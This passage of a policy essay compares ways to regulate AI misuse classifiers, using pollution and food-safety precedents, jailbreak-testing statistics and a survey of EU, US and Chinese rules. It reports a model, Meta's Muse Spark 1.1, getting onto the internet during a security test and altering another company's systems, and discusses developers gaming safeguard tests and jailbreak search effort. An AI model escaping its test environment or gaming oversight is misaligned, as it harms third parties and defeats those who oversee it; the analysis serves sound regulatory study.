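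The best-known objection is that rules of this kind discourage open development. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that licensing and liability laws put open developers at a disadvantage. A closed developer can comply more easily because it controls access to its model, while an open developer can't control what others do with its model and could face uncertain liability for it. If open developers stop releasing their best models, everyone else has to rent AI from a few large companies, and can't inspect or adapt it. The commentary argues that governments should have evidence of serious risk before they restrict anything, and in August 2025 it judged that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. That judgement is harder to defend now that an open-weight model can exploit four in five of the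 software flaws in Moonshot's test.

The objection is strong against making developers liable for what strangers do, but much weaker against a duty on hosts, because a host controls its own service. The commentary itself lists prompt filtering and activity monitoring by companies among the acceptable ways to reduce risk. Under such a duty, Moonshot could still publish its weights and anyone could still study them.

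Requiring hosts to run safeguards could indirectly discourage openness by making hosting more expensive. A 1% overhead would affect a large cloud company only slightly, but a small host without access to a shared probe would face the whole fixed cost and might stop offering the most capable models. Such a requirement also raises privacy concerns. Ansari notes that checking every request intrudes on users far more than checking how a company trained its model, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped. Many businesses choose open-weight models because they don't want outsiders reading their data.

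*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) takes a position between these two. It proposes limiting how openly a developer may release a model according to how dangerous the model proves in tests, so most models would remain open. It points out that Europe's code of practice for AI developers concentrates on safeguards before release because open-weight models are difficult to monitor afterwards. Copies on private machines are difficult to monitor, but a company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own service as easily as a closed developer can.

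Inspectors might find hosts easier to check than closed developers. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell from the outside whether a host is serving an open-weight model faithfully, by sending it the same prompts many times and comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. The method measures quality, but an inspector could test safety in a similar way by sending harmful requests to a host and to an unguarded copy of the same model. If the copy answers and the host refuses, the host's safeguard is probably responsible. Outsiders usually have no unguarded copy of a closed model to use for this comparison.

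A duty that covers only the most capable models, and lets hosts exempt customers they have vetted, would answer most of these objections. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion after the break-in. It recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse.

No duty on hosts would affect an attacker who rents 20 chips and runs the model privately. The company renting out the chips could check who the customer is, as Ansari's sources propose, but it wouldn't normally see the requests. Anyone with an internet connection could also still use hosts in countries without such a duty. A duty would therefore do most to stop people who lack the money or skill to run a large model themselves and don't find a host without safeguards.

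## Requiring a result or requiring a technology

A law that only required hosts to "run a safeguard" would achieve little, because a host could comply with a filter for a dozen keywords. The law could instead specify a device, a result or the way a company manages the risk. Pollution and food regulators have tried all three, and firms have mostly done what each rule rewarded and little more. For AI, a rule that names a device can go out of date within a year, while a rule that requires a result depends on someone measuring very rare failures. The best rule is probably a required safety plan with some testing for large developers and an approved tool for small ones.

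### One duty, three wordings

Suppose a government wants every company that sells access to a highly capable model to stop customers from getting help with biological weapons. The government could write that requirement in any of the following ways.

| | Technology standard | Performance standard | Management-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law says | Run one classifier on every prompt and another on every reply | In an approved test, let through no more than a set share of attacks and refuse no more than a set share of harmless requests | Work out how people could misuse the model, choose safeguards, test them, fix what fails and keep records |
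| What the regulator must know | Which design works, now and for as long as the law lasts | How to measure protection, and how much is enough | What a good plan looks like |
| What the firm may choose | The supplier and the details | Any method that passes | The methods and, within limits, the targets |
| How an inspector checks | Looks for the classifiers and confirms that they are on | Runs the test or audits the results | Reads the plan and compares it with the records |

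The performance standard needs its limit on refusals. Without one, a company could pass by refusing every question about biology.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that a performance standard suits problems where the government can measure results cheaply, and that a technology standard suits industries where firms are similar and their technology changes slowly. If results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly, they recommend a management-based rule, because the firms know far more than the regulator about what could go wrong.

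AI misuse mostly fits the last description. But Coglianese and Lazer add that parts of one problem can call for different rules, and that applies here. For example, companies that host the same open-weight model are much alike, and a regulator can measure false refusals more easily than missed attacks.

### Scrubbers that just passed

Popp tested whether the form of a rule affects what inventors work on. A late-1970s rule required most new coal plants to remove 90% of their sulfur dioxide. It was written as a performance standard, but in effect it required scrubbers. The 1990 law used tradable permits, so a plant that removed more than 90% could sell the permits it saved. Popp compared the two periods using patent counts and records of 180 scrubbers.

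| | Before the 1990 law | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| New scrubbers that removed more than 90% | 17% (of 41 under the late-1970s rule) | 85% (of 26) |
| Effect of one year's patents on the share that new scrubbers removed | +0.02 to 0.03 percentage points | +1.6 percentage points |
| Saving from one average patent in a scrubber's yearly operating cost | $4,077 | $6,445 |

Before 1990, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur dioxide. Under the late-1970s rule, 44% of scrubbers removed exactly 90% of the sulfur dioxide. In the 1990s, patented inventions both lowered costs and improved removal, and 73% of new scrubbers removed at least 95%.

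The comparison has some weaknesses. It includes only 26 scrubbers from the 1990s, and their owners had chosen to buy them, partly because the law gave extra permits to plants that removed at least 90% of their sulfur dioxide. Popp's measure of patented knowledge is also the same for every scrubber installed in a given year, so its estimated effect could include any other improvement made during the decade.

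The results show the weakness of setting a fixed threshold more than the weakness of requiring a particular device. An AI performance standard would also set a threshold, so a developer would gain from finding a cheaper way to meet it but not from exceeding it. Emissions permits avoided this problem by putting a price on every ton, but a government can't price AI misuse this way if it can't count the incidents.

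### Lead in gasoline

Refineries used to add lead to gasoline because it was a cheap way to raise octane, the fuel's resistance to igniting too early in the engine. As the US government reduced the amount of lead it allowed, refineries could install isomerization, a process that raises octane without lead. From late 1979 to late 1982, and again from 1988, each refinery had to meet its own limit. In the years between, a refinery that used less lead than the limit could sell its unused allowance to another refinery.

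In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, Kerr and Newell (2001) followed 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995, 63 of which installed the process. They compared the years of fixed limits, a performance standard, with the years in which refineries had more freedom. Neither system required a particular device.

Flexibility changed which refineries adopted the process. When refineries could trade lead rights, small ones with simple equipment almost stopped installing it, presumably because buying rights cost them less. Large, complex refineries continued, but Kerr and Newell's coefficients imply that they installed it at about 60% of their rate under fixed limits, a difference that could easily be chance. The years counted as flexible also include most of the 1970s, before trading began, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of trading.

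Even with fewer installations, the program met its environmental goals and saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar policies that didn't allow trading or saving permits for later, according to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003). *Leading the Charge*, a history of the program, reports that the option of buying lead rights instead of new equipment also helped win agreement to the stricter rules.

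AI developers couldn't trade the right to run without a safeguard, because attackers would move to any company that bought it. Looser limits for small AI developers would have the same problem. From 1979, the smallest refineries could use 2.65 grams of lead per gallon of gasoline, while large ones had to get down to 0.5. The looser limit did limited damage because small refineries made little gasoline.

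Kerr and Newell also tested whether lower costs lead to adoption. A 10% increase in the strictness of the lead rules was associated with a 40% higher rate of installation. A 10% fall in the price of the equipment was associated with a rate about 23% higher, but the range of uncertainty for that estimate includes no effect. The test of price was fairly weak because the researchers had only one national price series, which fell by about 30% over the period. Still, strictness predicted adoption better than cost did, as it had for scrubbers.

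### What sellers charged

A rule can also affect a technology's price. If the law requires a specific device, its makers know that customers have to buy it. One might therefore expect scrubbers to have cost less under tradable permits, which let power plants choose another method.

Perino (2010), in *Price Discrimination Based on Downstream Regulation*, found that among 65 scrubbers added to existing boilers, those at plants in the permit system cost about three times as much to install as similar ones at plants with emission limits. Perino argues that permits made a scrubber more valuable, because a plant with a fixed limit cleaned only enough of its exhaust to comply, while a plant with permits gained from cleaning all of it. Fewer than six firms sold scrubbers in an average year, so they could charge each plant according to what a scrubber was worth to it.

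Easier access to low-sulfur coal, the alternative to scrubbers, did hold scrubber prices down. Among plants in the permit system, scrubber prices were 1.8% higher for each 1% increase in distance from the Wyoming mines that produced most low-sulfur coal. Stricter emission limits also raised prices. Among plants outside the permit system, a 1% tighter limit went with a 0.4% higher price.

The threefold difference is less certain than it looks. All 24 scrubbers in the permit group dated from the 1990s, but only five of the 41 in the other group were installed in 1992 or later. Because Perino also allows for a general fall in prices from 1992, the estimate depends heavily on those five. The study also leaves out scrubbers that regulators required, so it can't show what happens to prices when a law requires a specific device.

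The risk of high prices for AI safeguards depends on who can supply them. Large developers build their own classifiers, and small developers can download free ones. But if a law accepted only classifiers from a few certified sellers, the sellers could charge small developers nearly as much as those developers would lose by leaving the market.

### If a law had named the 2025 design

If a legislature had written a technology standard in early 2025, it would probably have required separate classifiers for prompts and replies, because the best published design used them. Within a year, Anthropic had a system that cost 3.5% as much to run and seemed harder to break.

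The newer system would not have complied with the law, because its classifiers judge the prompt and reply together. Neither would Google's cyber probe, which reads only the prompt. A developer could have complied by running the old classifiers alongside the new system, but for a company that spends $1 billion a year on serving its models, that would have cost about $245 million a year, compared with $8 million for the new system alone.

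In practice the loss would have been smaller, because developers could have improved the required design. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its classifiers on a newer small model with better software, the cost of running it fell by two thirds. A similar improvement to the old pair of classifiers would have cut its overhead from 23.7% to about 8%. Scrubber makers made similar improvements under the rules of the 1970s. But the old design's main weakness was that each classifier saw only half of the exchange, and engineers couldn't have fixed that without breaking the law.

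A technology standard would also have to specify the classifiers' thresholds, or a company could set them so high that they never block anything. But the same score can mean different things in different classifiers.

Naming a technology makes the most sense when a government needs some protection quickly and the companies have little expertise. The company knows what to install, an inspector can check it in an afternoon, and nobody has to write or store a large set of dangerous test questions. Hosts of open-weight models fit this case well. A law could require them to run whatever probe the model's developer currently supplies, at the threshold the developer recommends. The developer could then improve the probe without waiting for a new law, but the rule would work only if the developer supplied a good one.

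### Six hundred thousand attacks

A performance standard would have allowed Anthropic's change of design. The difficulty is in showing that a system meets the standard.

Suppose the law allows fewer than 0.005 successful attacks per thousand attempts, which is about the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for their newest system. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts in a row all fail is:

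(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough failed attempts that a system with rate p would produce such a run only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small p:

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit of 0.005 per thousand means p = 0.000005, so the tester needs 600,000 attempts with no successes. If one attempt succeeds, the total needed rises to about 950,000.

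Many systems that meet the legal limit would fail this test. A system that lets through attacks at half the permitted rate would still have a 78% chance of at least one success in 600,000 attempts. At a tenth of the permitted rate, a system would fail about a quarter of the time. A developer that wanted to be confident of passing would have to get its rate far below the legal limit.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker sees how the system reacts to each attempt and changes the next one. Anthropic's testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, and the one who found the serious flaw in the newest system took 30 hours. At that pace, the tester would have made about 3,400 attempts, which are better thought of as one long search.

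At that pace, 600,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 175 searches of 30 hours each. If every search failed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/175, or 1.7%, on the share of searches that succeed. That is about one determined search in 60, which is much less reassuring than one attempt in 200,000. Even this limit assumes that attackers don't share ideas and that future attackers are no more skilled than the testers.

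The rate measured in the test no longer applies once an attacker finds a method that works. The attacker can reuse and publish the method, and nearly every attempt that copies it may succeed until the developer responds. An unchanged safeguard could therefore pass the test and fail almost every time a few days later.

A regulator could measure the effort an attack takes. In Anthropic's tests of the old pair of classifiers, attackers found four jailbreaks that got reasonably detailed answers to every forbidden question, after an average of 27 hours. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. A rule could require that a skilled team fail to find such a jailbreak in, say, 200 hours. This test would allow for attackers learning as they go, but the result would depend heavily on who was in the team, and Anthropic's times come from only five successes.

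### Where a performance test still works

Companies may also design for the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, treats the scandal as a warning about rules that require a result. An AI developer could cheat similarly by using stricter thresholds for the tester's account. It could also train its classifier on the test questions, perhaps unintentionally, and make it perform badly on anything else.

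Surprise tests through ordinary customer accounts would make cheating harder. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, suggests large penalties where fraud or evasion is likely. If cheating saves a company $10 million and the regulator has a 20% chance of catching it, the fine has to be more than $50 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Like liability, a fine that size wouldn't deter a company worth less than $50 million.

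*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) concludes that governments should look at how performance-based rules work in practice and compare them with the alternatives, not that they should give up on them. Performance tests are far more useful for common failures than for rare ones. A tester needs only about 60 attacks, all of them unsuccessful, to show that a safeguard stops 95% of a given kind of attack, and 3,000 harmless requests without a refusal to show that it refuses fewer than one in a thousand. Such tests would expose a classifier that somebody had switched off or set far too loosely. They also leave a developer completely free to choose its methods, which is the best argument for performance standards when the cheapest design changes every few months.

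A classifier is also easier to test than the model it protects. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that uniform performance tests suit general-purpose models badly because people use them for so many things. But they would still expect AI with a narrow job, such as a car's braking system, to pass a standard test for that job. A misuse classifier also has a fairly narrow job, although, unlike a braking system, it faces people who keep changing their methods to get past it.

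### Plans that inspectors have to read

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based rules for AI, which they compare to a leash that lets a dog explore while its owner holds on. A guardrail, by contrast, keeps traffic on a route chosen in advance, and they doubt that regulators can choose that route for AI. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, wouldn't stop a model from discriminating by zip code.

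American food regulators adopted this approach in the 1990s. Inspectors had traditionally checked meat by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria, and some products had to leave the plant before laboratory results came back. The new rules required each company to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points, monitor them, correct any failures and keep records.

Coglianese and Lazer describe mixed results for food safety plans. When the Department of Agriculture closely reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had left something out of its hazard analysis. But *Salmonella* fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The researchers had no comparison group, so other changes may explain part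 of the improvement, but the plans may have made food safer despite their flaws.

Some problems with meat inspection are likely to recur with AI. Meat inspectors could check whether a plant was following its plan, but many lacked the training to judge whether the plan was good. Two large inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plants' plans. Companies also had little reason to write down a hazard that was expensive to fix and that inspectors would probably never notice. An AI developer that knew its classifier missed threats hidden in data files would be similarly tempted to leave that out of its plan.

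The government would have far fewer AI plans to read. The department was responsible for about 5,000 plants, since those 47 were slightly less than 1% of the total, whereas perhaps a dozen companies develop the most capable models. A small team of experts could study each plan closely, if the government could hire people who might earn much more at the companies they were inspecting.

The rule also has to require the company to carry out its plan. Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but didn't require them to follow the plans. Toxic chemical use fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and the state credited its law for part of the drop. However, many other New England states without such laws also cut their toxic emissions faster than the national average. Planning alone may be enough when it shows a company how to save money, and using fewer chemicals often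 saves money. A stricter classifier usually costs the developer money and annoys customers, so an AI company would have less reason to follow its plan.

For large developers, a management-based rule still seems better than the alternatives. It can require a company to keep looking for new attacks and respond to them, which a single test can't do. The food regulators also combined their planning rules with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. An AI regulator could require a plan and add simple tests for crude attacks and false refusals, so that a company with a good plan would still fail if its classifier didn't work.

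### Who pays for the testing

Testing is a fixed cost, because the number of attempts depends on the failure rate the law allows, not on the company's size. At the pace of Anthropic's testers, 600,000 attempts would take about 5,300 hours, or $530,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is about 0.05% of the annual serving bill for a company that spends $1 billion on serving, but more than half for one that spends $1 million, and the company might have to pay it again for every new model. Automated attacks would make testing cheaper, but they might miss what a skilled person would find.

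Hosts that run the same model with the same safeguard could share one test. If 20 hosts shared it, each would pay about $26,000. A host that modified the model or changed the threshold would need some further testing, though probably much less than the full test.

Shared testing also helps settle who is responsible for a failure. In 2001, an American appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the Agriculture Department's legal powers, partly because they counted bacteria already on the meat when it reached the processor. A host could make a similar complaint if it failed a test because of a weakness in someone else's model. If the developer paid to test the model and the hosts paid to test the safeguard, each would be responsible for the part it controlled.

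The main risk is that a jailbreak that works on one host would work on all 20. Somebody would have to keep looking for new attacks after the first test and send every host the fixes. The choice of tester matters too. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private inspectors have a reason to be lenient with the firms that pay them. Hosts could instead pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the tester.

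### Approved tools and the right to differ

A regulator could also approve a default tool and let companies use another if they prove it works as well. The US Food and Drug Administration did this for food safety. A company could follow the agency's detailed guidance and expect it to accept the company's plan, or use another method after showing scientifically that it was equally safe. For AI, this approach would give small companies the certainty of a technology standard and still let large ones invent something better.

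The arrangement works only if it is practical for companies to prove that their method is as good as the default. Suppose the default tool misses 5% of the attacks in a standard test, and a company must show that its alternative misses no more than 7%. If the two tools are equally good, a manageable 1,500 or so attacks on each would give the company an 80% chance of showing this. But if both tools miss only 5 attacks per million, showing that the alternative is no more than twice as bad would take about 2.5 million attacks on each. The regulator would therefore have to compare tools using attacks difficult enough to get past both fairly often.

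Coglianese and Lazer also note that firms may come to treat guidance as binding and lose the freedom it formally gives them. A cautious company lawyer would probably recommend the approved default even if the engineers had a better tool. An expiry date would help, because the regulator would have to compare the default with newer designs before renewing it. A default approved in January 2025 would have needed replacing by January 2026.

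The regulator may not yet have a suitable classifier to approve as a safeguard against biological weapons. The free classifiers that LatchBio tested either missed most concealed threats or blocked about half of routine research. Approving one of them would do more to protect companies from the regulator than to protect the public from attacks. A better default might be a classifier that a large developer already uses, supplied only to vetted hosts.

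### Rules that tighten when costs fall

A law could also tie its requirements to cost, for example by requiring the strongest tested safeguard that adds no more than 2% to the cost of serving a model. In early 2025, Anthropic's pair of classifiers would have exceeded that limit, and developers could have complied with something much weaker. By early 2026, the same law would have required protection at least as good as the probe-first system. As safeguards became cheaper, even developers that gained nothing from them would have to adopt them. American permits for new power plants have worked in a similar way since 1977.

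One objection is that inventors would lose part of their reward. Popp describes this as a ratchet effect: firms may avoid developing better technology because the regulator will respond with a stricter standard. Suppose a developer that spends $1 billion a year on serving finds a way to cut its safeguard overhead from 2% to 1%, saving $10 million. If the regulator soon demands extra protection that costs another 1%, the saving disappears, so the developer might keep the discovery secret or never look for it.

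Competition could instead give a developer a reason to publish the design of a better safeguard and show the regulator how cheap it is. A developer that already uses the safeguard loses nothing when the rule tightens, while its rivals have to catch up.

The timing of reviews would affect both incentives. The American clean air law of 1970 called for a review of its standards for new plants every four years, but Anthropic replaced its classifier design three times in about a year. An annual review would keep up better with changes like these. If each stricter requirement took effect a year after the review, the developer in the example would keep at least $10 million from its discovery, and smaller companies would have time to install the new safeguard.

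## What current laws require of runtime safeguards

None of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe requires a company to run a misuse classifier. Europe requires developers of the largest models to reduce serious risks by methods they choose, and three American states require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. A Chinese standard does name keyword lists and classifiers, but it mostly covers political and offensive content. The strongest American pressure so far came from export controls, which the federal government used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

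| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Who has to comply | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | A procedure: assess and reduce serious risks | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure and a procedure: publish a safety framework and follow it | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
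| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The same, in more detail | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in stages, 2027 and 2028 | The same, plus a yearly audit | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025, formally only recommended | A safeguard and a result: screen what users type, and keep 90% of outputs acceptable | Anyone offering generative AI to the public | None in the standard itself |
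| US federal review | Voluntary, with few published details | Access for the government before release | Leading closed models, apparently | No fine, but the government may restrict the model |

### Europe: any method that works

The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to supply documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

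The Act doesn't specify how to reduce the risks. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and a developer can either sign it or show that another approach is adequate. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to set their own limits on acceptable risk and use safety measures robust enough to withstand jailbreaks. Its examples of such measures include filtering inputs and outputs, filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and releasing the model in stages. A developer whose other measures were good enough could comply without a classifier.

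Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral had not published a safety framework by June 2026, but that isn't necessarily a breach. Signatories must give their framework to regulators, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risks.

Developers of free and open models are exempt from some documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, they have the same duty to reduce the risks as developers of closed models, but fewer ways to do so. Because users can delete a runtime filter, open developers would have to rely more on measures such as filtering training data.

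Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, can now demand information, examine models, order corrections and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

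The AI Office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Under draft rules that Rijo (2026) describes in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years, so a fine could come long after the breach.

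The "whichever is higher" rule exposes small developers to fines that are large relative to their turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, 3% is €1.5 million, but the maximum fine is still €15 million, or 30% of turnover. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July according to Digital Policy Alert, offers some relief. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists simpler documentation and tailored penalty caps for a new category of "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Those caps probably do not help model developers, because the Act's original concession for small firms applied to fines over AI systems, not fines on developers of general-purpose models. The code of practice also lets smaller signatories ask the AI Office for help evaluating their models.

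### Three states, one template

*California SB 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they apply "mitigations" to catastrophic risks. Each company chooses its own mitigations, so a framework without a classifier could comply. But if a company promises a classifier and then switches it off, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

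A voluntary promise becomes binding once a company puts it in its framework, which partly addresses Amodei's worry that companies would drop their classifiers to save money. The company can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If the framework doesn't set a threshold for blocking, the company can probably weaken the classifier without breaking any promise.

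The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of the misuse that cyber classifiers are meant to prevent. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with weapons is enough to count, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out itself with no meaningful human oversight. The definition doesn't seem to cover a criminal who gets an exploit from a chatbot and launches the attack personally, however much damage the attack does.

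Developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ training operations but whose revenue is below $500 million have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the law's civil fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would risk little.

New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds and most of its wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail" and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

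New York nearly enacted stricter requirements. The bill that its legislature passed in 2025 required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" and prohibited them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment later removed both provisions. It also cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

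Illinois added the most useful new element, independent audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require them, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, and requires the developer to publish the report with redactions. An auditor could therefore check whether a promised classifier is really on, which outsiders usually can't do. But the auditor's job is to check compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

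### Models below the threshold

All three state laws depend on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and many powerful models may fall below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less computation than that. The state laws also count later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, but this probably doesn't bring those models over the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic's figure already includes those stages.

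Anthropic probably still counts as a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter on the post points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ operations. But the frameworks only have to cover models above the threshold, and the same commenter guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it. If so, a promise to run classifiers on Opus 4.8 would be voluntary under state law, even though Anthropic uses that model to answer some of the requests that Opus 5's safeguards block.

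Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so it is more likely to include such models. California may lower its own threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

### China's keyword lists

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is the clearest technology standard in force for AI safeguards. It requires providers to screen what users type with "keywords, classification models, and other means" and to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. Providers must also have enough human monitors for the size of the service. If the model runs on a customer's own device, the provider must include a module that checks the model's output with a keyword list or similar method and keeps logs.

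An appendix describes what an assessor should look for. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the provider should update it at least once a week. However, the appendix is "for reference" and treats keywords and classifiers as examples of acceptable methods, so a provider with a different method might pass. An earlier version of the rules (also translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) put the keyword list and the classifiers in a chapter of requirements.

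The standard also requires at least 90% of the model's outputs on a set of test questions to be free of 31 listed risks. This applies to outputs before any further processing, so filtering the replies wouldn't help a provider pass. The screening rule therefore matters more for runtime safeguards. The appendix adds a second test, in which the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and, to limit false refusals as any such test must, no more than 5% of the ones it ought to answer.

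These tests are far too loose to reveal much about rare, dangerous failures. They also cover different topics from those that worry Anthropic and OpenAI. The 31 risks include subversion of state power, harm to the national image, discrimination, defamation and disclosure of trade secrets. None is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, although the categories for terrorism, national security and other illegal content might cover some requests about them.

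The standard includes no fines, and the Standardization Administration of China classes it as recommended, not mandatory. But China has a registration system for services that could influence public opinion, and officials can use the standard to assess them, so a company that ignored it might have trouble getting permission to operate. CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among its AI companies.

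Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Both companies have disclosed very little about their safeguards, but their public services in China very likely have some. It is unknown whether those services screen for help with weapons.

### Federal pressure without a statute

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

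It is unclear what part safeguards played in the models' return. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer that doesn't know what the government wants may add more safeguards than necessary, or the wrong ones.

The review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to lobbying led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. He argues against the exclusion using the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this should not exempt it from the testing a closed version would get.

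A common objection is that safety testing is pointless for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safety training from closed models by fine-tuning them. This is true, but only a closed developer can keep its classifiers running on a fine-tuned model. He is more convincing about enforcement, though his argument there mainly supports regulating the companies that host the models. Most people get open-weight models from a website such as Hugging Face or use them through a large cloud company, and American law can reach both.

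### Anthropic's proposal

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that state transparency laws were the right first step but are no longer enough. Anthropic supported all three laws and now wants Congress to treat the most powerful models more like aircraft. Under its proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

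The proposal doesn't name a safeguard, and its effect on safeguards would depend on what the testers examine. If they test the model together with its classifiers, a developer can pass by adding better classifiers. If they test the model alone, classifiers won't help, and the developer has to remove the dangerous ability from the model.

Amodei himself raises some of the objections, including that regulators often know too little to judge complicated trade-offs and that rules written too early can create useless paperwork while missing the real danger. He thinks this was a good reason to wait in 2023 and 2024, but that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview show that rules are now needed for cybersecurity, with biology perhaps next. He also accepts that officials could abuse a power to block releases, and wants protections against political favouritism. The June withdrawals strengthen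 that concern, but they also show that the government can already stop a release without being bound by any of the limits he proposes.

Other objections are harder to answer. Nobody has a reliable way to show that a safeguard fails only a few times in a million, so testers would have to rely heavily on their own judgement to decide what counts as "unacceptable risk". A threshold based on computation could miss capable models, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests. Anthropic could afford the testing more easily than a smaller competitor and already does much of it, so it has a commercial interest in making its rivals do the same. That interest is a reason to have somebody else write the details, but not to reject the idea. Open-weight developers would object most, because they could lose the right to release a model over misuse that they can't monitor.

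### What the rules add to the private benefit

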